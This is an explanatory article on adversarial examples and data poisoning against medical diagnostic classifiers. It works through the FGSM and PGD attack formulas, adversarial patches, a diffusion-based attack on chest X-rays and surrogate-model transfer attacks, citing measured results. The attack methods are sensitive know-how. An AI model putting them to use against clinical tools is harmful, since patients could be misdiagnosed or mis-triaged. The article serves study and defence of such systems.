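# Adversarial examples and data poisoning in medical diagnosis

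## What does it mean to mislead a diagnostic classifier?

Adversarial examples and data poisoning are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. In medicine the target is usually a classifier, a trained model that assigns an input, such as an X-ray, to a class, such as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) or "no finding". An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model answers wrongly, although the medical content stays the same. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, altering or adding examples in the model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves.

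Hospitals already use such models. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 English hospital trusts in one national programme were using AI tools for chest X-rays or CT scans (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*). By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*).

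### From pixels to a diagnosis

CheXNet, the classifier that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built to recognise fourteen chest diseases, might be given a frontal chest X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax. CheXNet is now dated, but its basic design is still in use. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system developed for hospitals in Thailand that has the same type of 121-layer network at its core.

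The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves 50,176 brightness values. (The Thai system keeps 1024 × 1024, over a million.) These values pass through the network's layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on. A network of this kind has about seven million weights, which hold whatever the model has learned about lungs and stay fixed while it is in use.

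The last layer produces one raw score, z, for each disease. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Developers call p a probability, though nothing guarantees that 88 of every 100 patients with a p of 0.88 have the disease.

A diagnostic classifier outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software reports the disease. That choice is a human judgement about which mistakes are worse. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) used a separate threshold for each abnormality, selected for the best F1 score (a single figure that combines the share of diseased cases found with the share of positive reports that are correct) and fixed before the final test. Chamveha and colleagues instead started from how trustworthy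 a positive result has to be in the clinic for each disease, then balanced missed cases against false alarms.

After the classifier's score is compared with a threshold, a person in most places still makes the diagnosis. Ramsay and colleagues found that staff in the English programme were supposed to look at the software's reading only after making their own. So misleading the classifier does not automatically mislead the doctor. But some of these tools also move urgent cases to the front of the queue, and a wrong score can put a patient in the wrong place before anyone has looked at the image.

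### Where the weights come from

A diagnostic classifier learns its weights from labelled examples. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with a network that already recognised everyday photographs and trained it further on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image was labelled with the diseases present. A program had extracted these labels from radiologists' written reports, so the answers the model was trained to match were themselves software output.

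Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, which is the loss. For one disease and one image it is

L = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the label reports the disease as present and 0 if not. For the patient with the pneumothorax y is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss is −log p. A model that gives this image a score of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. Confident mistakes are expensive. With fourteen diseases the fourteen losses add up.

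The training program takes a small batch of images (sixteen for CheXNet) and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Results on a separate set of images, the validation set, show when to stop. The final test uses another set that the training program has never processed.

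Neither adversarial examples nor data poisoning requires a bug in the software. The loss depends on the weights, the image and the label. Ordinary training holds the images and labels fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To make an adversarial example, an attacker can run much the same calculation on the trained model, but hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. An attacker who poisons the data changes the images or labels before training, so the training program lowers the loss on the altered data.

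### Measuring how often the model is right

Accuracy alone is a poor guide in medicine. Of the 874,858 X-rays that Chamveha and colleagues collected, 472 showed a pneumothorax. A program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be right on more than 99.9% of them but miss every pneumothorax. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for people with and without the disease. The eight cases below are invented and use a threshold of 0.5.

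| Patient | Truth | Score | Model's answer | Score after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumothorax | 0.95 | pneumothorax | 0.05 |
| B | pneumothorax | 0.80 | pneumothorax | 0.10 |
| C | pneumothorax | 0.60 | pneumothorax | 0.20 |
| D | pneumothorax | 0.30 | no finding (missed) | 0.15 |
| E | healthy | 0.70 | pneumothorax (false alarm) | 0.90 |
| F | healthy | 0.40 | no finding | 0.85 |
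| G | healthy | 0.20 | no finding | 0.95 |
| H | healthy | 0.10 | no finding | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, also three of four. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.25, the model would also catch patient D but would wrongly flag patient F.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table has 16 such pairs. A and B each outscore all four healthy patients, C outscores three, and D outscores two, so the diseased patient scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, giving an AUC of 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

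A model's sensitivity can fall even when its AUC doesn't. Suppose that another hospital's X-ray machine lowered all eight original scores by a fifth. The order and the AUC would not change, but patient C's score would drop from 0.60 to 0.48 and the model would miss a second pneumothorax. Something similar happened when Chamveha and colleagues tested the Thai system at thirteen hospitals other than the one that supplied its training data. Mean AUC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, while mean sensitivity fell from 92% to 82%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67% although the AUC was still 0.983. They suggest that the fixed threshold was no longer right for the new hospitals. That fits the atelectasis result well but the lung nodule result less well, because the AUC for nodules fell from 0.991 to 0.936, which means the ranking had also got worse.

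The last column of the table shows a different kind of failure. Every diseased patient now scores below every healthy one, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all zero. Damage that only destroyed the information in the images would move the AUC towards 0.5. To get an AUC well below that, someone has to lower the scores of diseased patients and raise those of healthy ones, which requires knowing the correct diagnoses.

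### Two points of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Attacks with adversarial examples, called evasion in this vocabulary, happen when the model is in use and its weights are already fixed. One form of poisoning, the backdoor, involves both stages. The attacker plants a mark in the training data and later puts the same mark, the trigger, on the image they want the model to misclassify.

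In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues treat theft of information as a separate class of attack. With enough queries to a model, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, or reconstruct part of that record. This is serious for a hospital, but it doesn't make the diagnoses less accurate. An attacker can also use queries to copy the model, then practise adversarial examples on the copy. An intruder who breaks into a hospital's computers and rewrites a patient's report doesn't need machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional computer security.

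They also leave out ordinary inaccuracy. Nobody intended the missed cases in the thirteen Thai hospitals, which came from distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) clearly distinguished error from attack in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. The noise that makes a classifier label a benign mole malignant is calculated and has, they wrote, "near-zero probability of occurring by chance", so the success of such an attack does not show that the model is unreliable on normal images.

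That is right for calculated noise. But the same article also counts rotating a photograph to a carefully chosen angle as an attack, and a dermatologist could hold the camera at that angle by accident. No one could then tell from the image alone whether the error was an attack, because the two cases differ only in intention.

### What the change leaves alone

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, which has three parts. The altered image is the original plus a perturbation, x̂ = x + δ. The model's answer for x̂ differs from the true label y. The distance between x and x̂ is at most a limit, ε. Most research measures that distance by the largest change to any single pixel, so ε is the most any pixel may change.

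The formula, read literally, also covers an image that the model gets wrong without any change, since δ may be zero. Researchers measuring an attack therefore have to compare its results with the model's errors on the unaltered images. The formula also assumes that the true label is known, which is less safe in medicine than with photographs of cats. Four radiologists labelled the same 420 X-rays for Rajpurkar and colleagues, and when each was scored on pneumonia against the others, the F1 scores ran from 0.36 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It can be hard to say that a model has been misled on a borderline image, because specialists would not agree on the correct label.

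The limit ε is a proxy for the medical requirement that a competent doctor should reach the same diagnosis from both images. Keeping the change small is one way to meet this requirement. A visible sticker in the corner of a skin photograph also meets it, provided the sticker does not cover the mole, and can still mislead a classifier.

A forged scan is different because someone has changed its medical content, for example by painting a tumour into a CT scan or erasing one. A model that reports the painted tumour has classified the image correctly, and a radiologist may well report the same, but the image doesn't show the patient's true condition. Submitting a genuine image of a different patient is a cruder way to achieve the same effect. Even a perfectly robust classifier wouldn't protect against either attack, because the defence is to prove where the image came from and that nobody has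 altered it since.

### Goal, knowledge and access

Judging whether a model is vulnerable requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can access and change.

Attacks on a diagnostic classifier can have different goals. One attacker wants the model to miss a single patient's cancer. Another wants every mole from a certain clinic to be classified as malignant, and a third only wants the model to perform so badly that the hospital stops using it. Vassilev and colleagues class the first two as integrity violations and the third as an availability breakdown.

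An attacker who has the model's internal weights can carry out a white-box attack, while one who lacks them is limited to a black-box attack. NIST uses "black-box" more narrowly, for attackers who know next to nothing about the model, and uses "gray-box" for the wide range of cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of network but not its weights, or who has similar training data. NIST concedes that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but researchers study it to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

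An attacker's access often determines which kind of attack is possible. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier calls the photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic can use adversarial examples because it takes the photograph and so has full control of the input, though it probably has no access to the model's weights or training data. Someone who contributes labelled X-rays to a public research collection can instead poison the training data by altering examples, perhaps including their labels, but will most likely never handle the image of the patient whom the finished model later misdiagnoses. A defence against one of these attacks may not work against the other.

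### A short history

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2004 and call the common starting date of 2014 a misconception. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied machine learning against opponents who adapt to it, such as spammers who reword messages to get past a filter. The first poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against a spam filter. In 2013 and 2014, Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues showed that deep image classifiers misclassify altered pictures that look unchanged to a person. The topic, until then a specialist concern of computer security, became one of the busiest in machine learning. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) extended this work to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, first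 released in April 2018. They attacked classifiers for photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and close-up images of moles, and with white-box access reduced the accuracy of all three to zero.

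## How can a change too small to see reverse a diagnosis?

An attacker who wants to alter an X-ray unnoticed can change each pixel only slightly, but can change about fifty thousand of them. The attack's success depends on correctly choosing whether to brighten or darken each one.

### The gradient of the loss

The attacker finds these directions with the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. If the number is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If it is negative, the loss rises when the pixel gets darker. Software calculates all these numbers in one backward pass through the network, from the loss to the pixels, much as it calculates the adjustments to the weights during training.

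Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, x̂ the altered one, y the true label, θ the model's weights and ε the most that any pixel may change. The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1, so each pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM ignores how large each number in the gradient is because the limit applies to every pixel separately. Changing a pixel with little influence by the full ε still raises the loss slightly, and it doesn't reduce how much the other pixels may change.

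This version is untargeted, so the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that class. With only two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the two attacks are equivalent.

### Fifty thousand small pushes

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with no hidden layers, which multiplies each pixel by one weight and adds up the results:

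z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.002 or −0.002. The attack does not use the constant b, which shifts all scores equally. A healthy patient's X-ray gets a raw score of −1.5 for pneumothorax, which the sigmoid function converts to 18%. The threshold is 50%, so the software reports no finding. The attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

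For this classifier, the gradient at pixel i is (p − y) · wᵢ. The patient is healthy, so y is 0. Since p is 0.18, p − y is positive and the gradient has the same sign as the weight. FGSM therefore brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Both changes raise the score, because darkening a pixel with a negative weight reduces the amount it subtracts. One pixel adds only 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004, but all 50,176 together add about 2.0. The score rises from −1.5 to +0.5, the probability rises from 18% to 62%, and the software reports a pneumothorax.

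Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker. The changes are just as large, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The score typically moves by the square root of the number of pixels times a single pixel's contribution, which is 224 × 0.00004, or about 0.009. That is about 1/224 of the shift from aligned changes, and the probability stays at 18%. To move the score by 2.0, random noise would typically have to change each pixel by about 4.5, several times the range from black to white.

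Goodfellow and colleagues calculate the aligned shift as ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For weights of a given size, the shift grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n. A radiologist sees faint speckle with no anatomical shape in the altered X-ray, but the speckle matches the weights the classifier uses to add up the pixels.

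The example slightly overstates what an attacker can do, since a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter. But Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A perturbation of that size is large, although the digits, which are almost pure black and white, stay readable. For a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the limit does more damage than the one FGSM produces.

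### Taking many smaller steps

A deep network isn't linear, so the gradient at the original image is reliable only for images close to it. After a large step, some pixels may have moved in a direction that no longer helps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version of this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test:

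xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the size of one step. The projection Π returns any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel's original brightness is 0.500, the limit is 0.02 and the step is 0.005, four upward steps bring it to 0.520. A fifth would bring it to 0.525, so the projection returns it to 0.520. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can move back down. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. The attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the most damaging result.

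Kurakin and colleagues found that repeated attacks misled a classifier of everyday photographs more often, and with finer changes, than the one-step attack, FGSM. They tested the attacks on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection. FGSM halved the share of images for which the classifier's first answer was correct, even at the smallest limit they tried, 2 of 255 brightness levels. Raising the limit to 32 barely reduced accuracy further, and at high limits FGSM obscured the picture with noise.

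A repeated attack could still get stuck on a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final images differed, but their losses were very similar, and no run ended with a far higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Researchers therefore treat PGD as the strongest attack of this kind. But when PGD fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist.

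### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues used PGD for the attacks that reduced medical classifiers to zero accuracy. They trained three ResNet-50 models, fifty-layer networks already trained to recognise everyday photographs. The first detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) serious enough to need a specialist, the second detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up skin images. They ran the attack for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, aiming for the wrong answer on every test image.

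They also tried something quite different, an adversarial patch. This is a small, plainly visible picture that the attacker pastes onto the image. The attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like but leaves the rest alone. The patch p̂ is the one that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T))].

A is the image X with the patch p rotated and rescaled by T and pasted in at location L. P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen class, ŷ. E is the average over many images, locations and rotations. Because of this averaging, one finished patch works on images the attacker has never seen, whereas PGD has to calculate a new perturbation for each image.

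A patch might cause errors just by covering the mole or distracting from it. To control for this, Finlayson and colleagues cut patches from genuine medical images, choosing those the model assigned most confidently to the target class, and pasted them in at the same scale. The table gives accuracy, then AUC. Both attacks are white-box.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
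| Unaltered | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| Patch from a genuine image | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |

The models misclassified every image altered with PGD, and their average confidence on these images was 100%, up from between 90% and 96% on the unaltered ones. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have sent any of the altered images.

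The control shows that a patch can do some of this damage without being adversarial. A genuine patch lowered the AUC for chest X-rays and skin images to about 0.5, even though accuracy on the X-rays hardly changed. But it had little effect on the retinal model, and it never inverted the ranking, which the adversarial patch did in all three models.

A patch also doesn't require anyone to edit the image file. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an ophthalmologist could fix one to the camera lens, so that every eye looked diseased to the software, but they only pasted theirs in digitally. Faint perturbations can also still work after being captured by a camera, at least with everyday photographs. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong.

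### Are medical images easier to attack?

An attacker needs far less than the limit of 0.02. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 models for the same three tasks with limits from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, about a fifth of Finlayson's limit, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. FGSM at the same limit reduced it to 1% on retinal images, 2% on X-rays and 30% on skin images. Even at 0.3/255, the chest X-ray model classified fewer than 1% of images correctly under PGD.

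Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a file with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If someone altered a 224 × 224 image by 0.3/255 and saved it in such a file, rounding would erase the whole change. The result reveals a lot about the model, but an attacker would need either a larger change or a way to feed unrounded numbers straight into the software.

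Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, and gave two explanations. One is that the detailed texture of biological tissue might make the model sensitive to areas unrelated to the disease. When they mapped the regions of each image where small changes most affect the model's loss, these regions were much larger in some medical images than in photographs. They considered texture only a partial explanation, since many photographs also have complex textures.

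They favoured the explanation that the networks are too big for the job. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and telling a healthy retina from a diseased one may need a much smaller network. They found simple patterns in the middle layers of their medical models, where the photograph model had complex shapes. They also plotted the loss as they moved each image in two adversarial directions. It rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. A steep loss explains why tiny changes succeed, but all their medical models were the same size, so the experiment can't show that size made the loss steep. Testing that would require training smaller networks on the same images and repeating the attack.

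The comparison with photographs is looser than the conclusion suggests, because Ma and colleagues did not attack a photograph classifier to the same standard. They took their benchmark, that attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255, from a graph by Kurakin and colleagues. That graph showed targeted attacks, which had to make the classifier choose the answer it ranked least likely out of a thousand. The medical attacks only had to switch the classifier from one of two answers to the other. Kurakin and colleagues also used fewer steps, about ten at a limit of 8/255, while Ma and colleagues used twenty for PGD.

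A more recent measurement narrows the gap. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used targeted PGD with 100 steps to attack a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 66.5% at 1/255 and to 3.7% at 3/255, so the attacker needed roughly 3/255, well below 8/255. The medical models still look more fragile, because they had already failed at 1/255. However, the medical images have about 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, and the linear example shows why having more pixels to change helps an attacker.

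Ma's chest X-ray classifier also performed poorly on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 94%, but its AUC was only 0.61, not far above guessing. Misleading a classifier that barely recognises a pneumothorax is not much of an achievement. The retinal and skin models were better, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79. Finlayson's X-ray model, at 0.937, was a fairer test, and it also fell to zero, but under the larger limit.

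The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also describes medical models as substantially less stable than photograph models, citing accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004 (about 1/255). These figures are further evidence that medical classifiers fail under tiny changes. To show that they fail more easily because the images are medical, researchers would have to train equally good models on medical images and photographs of the same size, with the same number of classes, and attack them in the same way.

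### Why the weakness exists at all

Photograph classifiers have the same weakness, so texture and network size could at most explain a difference in degree. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a general explanation, which the worked example illustrates. Deep networks consist largely of linear operations because these make training easier, so small aligned changes add up in them much as they do in a linear classifier.

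Goodfellow's account is wrong if taken literally. Many networks are made up of linear pieces joined at bends, and his account requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path between such pairs and found that they lay on different pieces, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A weaker form of the adding-up argument still holds, since the loss can rise a long way along a path with many bends. But it doesn't explain why training should produce weights that respond to patterns no doctor would recognise.

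Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns are real. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the limit, to make the average as low as possible. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might accompany a disease in the training images but be so weak that a 1% change reverses it. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, so the model learns non-robust features as well as robust ones.

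They tested this by building a training set from CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph, they picked a wrong class at random, altered the image slightly until a trained model gave that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the result could be a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It can only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained something that really does distinguish cats from dogs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0%.

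That is strong evidence that such features exist, but not that they account for every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, because if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

Crawford and colleagues separated two kinds of adversarial example by training four more models identical to the target except for their random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the other four models' answers, it probably alters a feature that all of them learned from the data. If it changes only the target's answer, it exploits a quirk of that model's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. At a perturbation size of 1/255, 64% of the successful adversarial examples barely affected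 the other models, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs were also easier to disrupt. A slight random rotation, crop, flip or colour change restored the correct answer for about 86% of adversarial examples built to affect only one model, compared with under 5% of those made with ordinary PGD.

Crawford and colleagues traced the bugs to places where the loss is steep, and Ma and colleagues had also found steep loss around medical images. Many of the successful attacks at 1/255 on retinas and X-rays may therefore be bugs of one particular model rather than evidence of fragile medical features. This is a guess, because Crawford and colleagues worked only with photographs of objects and house numbers. If it is right, such perturbations should often fail against a second model trained on the same medical images.

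### Changes that do not look like noise

All the faint perturbations so far are noise, and ε limits its strength. But a larger numerical change, like the difference between images from two X-ray machines, can look more natural than a small one. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) used an image generator to search for natural-looking changes.

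Their generator was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The attack compresses a real X-ray into a shorter list of numbers, adds some noise, and has the generator remove the noise and rebuild the image. The prompt reads "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The rebuilt X-ray goes to the classifier. The attacker then follows the gradient backwards through the classifier and the generator, keeping the weights of both fixed and adjusting only the part that converts the prompt into numbers. After enough rounds, the prompt makes the generator rebuild the X-ray in a way that the classifier gets wrong. The program keeps the successful version closest to the original.

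Pal and colleagues tested three types of network, first on one disease, atelectasis, and then on fifteen at once. The table gives AUCs.

| Task and network | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Fifteen diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
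| Fifteen diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fifteen diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The rebuilt X-rays were also closer to the originals. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM, which left visible noise all over the image. In one example, the classifier diagnosed emphysema in an X-ray labelled as showing an effusion (fluid around the lung). It also diagnosed disease in X-rays labelled as having no finding.

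The diffusion attack had the lowest AUC in every row, but the PGD results are suspiciously weak. PGD barely affected the ResNet looking for atelectasis, whereas Finlayson and Ma had used it to drive ResNets' scores to zero. It also did less damage than FGSM, normally the weaker attack, on two of the three atelectasis models. Pal and colleagues report no size limit for either method, so poor settings are a likely reason. The study shows that natural-looking changes can mislead a classifier, but it does not show that they work better than a well-run PGD attack.

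Several of the AUCs are also close to 0.5, as they would be if the images had only lost information. Even without an attacker, compressing an X-ray and rebuilding it with a general-purpose generator could blur details that a classifier needs. Pal and colleagues report no control in which the same X-rays were rebuilt with an ordinary prompt, which would show how much of the drop comes from this process. Finlayson and colleagues used genuine patches for the same purpose. The two atelectasis results near 0.4 are harder to explain by blurring.

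The changes must also leave the medical content intact. A clinician compared the X-rays and gave the same diagnosis before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of those in the fifteen-disease test. In the other quarter of the fifteen-disease images, the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, and a classifier that changes its answer along with the clinician has not necessarily made a mistake. Pal and colleagues call the clinical assessment a first step and want several radiologists to repeat it and measure how often they agree. Without that, it's hard to say how many of the clinician's diagnoses changed because of the attack, since a clinician who reads the same borderline X-ray twice may also give two different answers.

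## How much must an attacker know about the model?

The attacks that reduced medical classifiers to zero accuracy required the model's weights, which an outsider rarely has. An attacker without the weights can use a black-box attack instead. They can calculate the perturbation on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also misleads the target, or they can send the target one altered image after another and learn from its outputs.

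### Borrowing another model's gradient

An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model and fools another. To exploit this, the attacker trains a surrogate model to recognise the same disease as the target, runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, and submits the altered image to the target. The formulas stay the same, except that θ now stands for the surrogate's weights.

The invented linear classifier from the earlier worked example shows why an attacker without the target's weights needs a close surrogate, a larger perturbation, or some of each. At ε = 0.02, moving every pixel in the right direction raised the classifier's score by 2.0, from −1.5 to +0.5. Suppose the attacker has to take the directions from a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's at only 60% of the pixels. Then 60% of the changes raise the target's score and 40% lower it, so the net shift is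 a fifth of 2.0, or 0.4. The probability of pneumothorax rises from 18% to 25%, and the software still reports no finding. To change the diagnosis, the signs would have to match at about 87% of the pixels at this ε, or about 69% if ε doubles to 0.04.

Finlayson and colleagues made PGD images on a surrogate very similar to the target model. These images cut the target's accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The AUC was below 0.1 in all three tasks, so even the skin classifier ranked most patients in the wrong order, and the models' average confidence stayed above 90%. Adversarial patches transferred better than this faint noise on X-rays and skin images, leaving accuracies of 9.7% and 1.4%.

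But the surrogate was nearly identical to the target, with the same type of network, the same pretraining on everyday photographs and the same medical training images. An outsider might not know any of these details. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that many supposedly black-box attacks on image classifiers rely on such inside knowledge, for example the target's training data or just its number of classes, which makes the attacks seem to transfer better than they do.

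### Taking the attacker's advantages away

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, removed these advantages one at a time. Their three tasks were detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, fourteen diseases in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in small image tiles of lymph-node tissue. For each task they trained networks of two architectures (arrangements of layers), Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks started with weights already trained on ImageNet photographs (pre-training), and others started with random weights.

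They also split the patients in each training collection into two halves, so that a surrogate could be trained on the same images as the target or on images of different patients. For the retinal task, each half held about 39,000 images.

Each pixel could change by at most ε = 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 of 255 levels. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit as the largest change that still looked subtle, judging mainly by eye and without a blinded test on doctors. At this limit, the noise was almost invisible on retinal and tissue images but faintly visible on X-rays.

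The table gives AUCs averaged over the two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and both architectures. In the attack rows, the target and surrogate models start from the same kind of weights.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
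| Target with random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random start, different architecture, half as many images from other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the retinal task, an attacker who matched everything but the weights reduced the target model's performance as much as one who had the weights. An attacker who faced a randomly initialised target, and who had the wrong architecture and half as many images from other patients, barely reduced its performance. To check that the noise had to be adversarial, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation, which kept the same changes but moved them to random pixels. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01 in any task.

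For attacks on the retinal model, pre-training the surrogate mattered more than matching the target's architecture. Attacks built on a surrogate with the same architecture but no pre-training lowered the pre-trained target's AUC only to 0.80, while those built on a pre-trained surrogate with a different architecture lowered it to 0.24.

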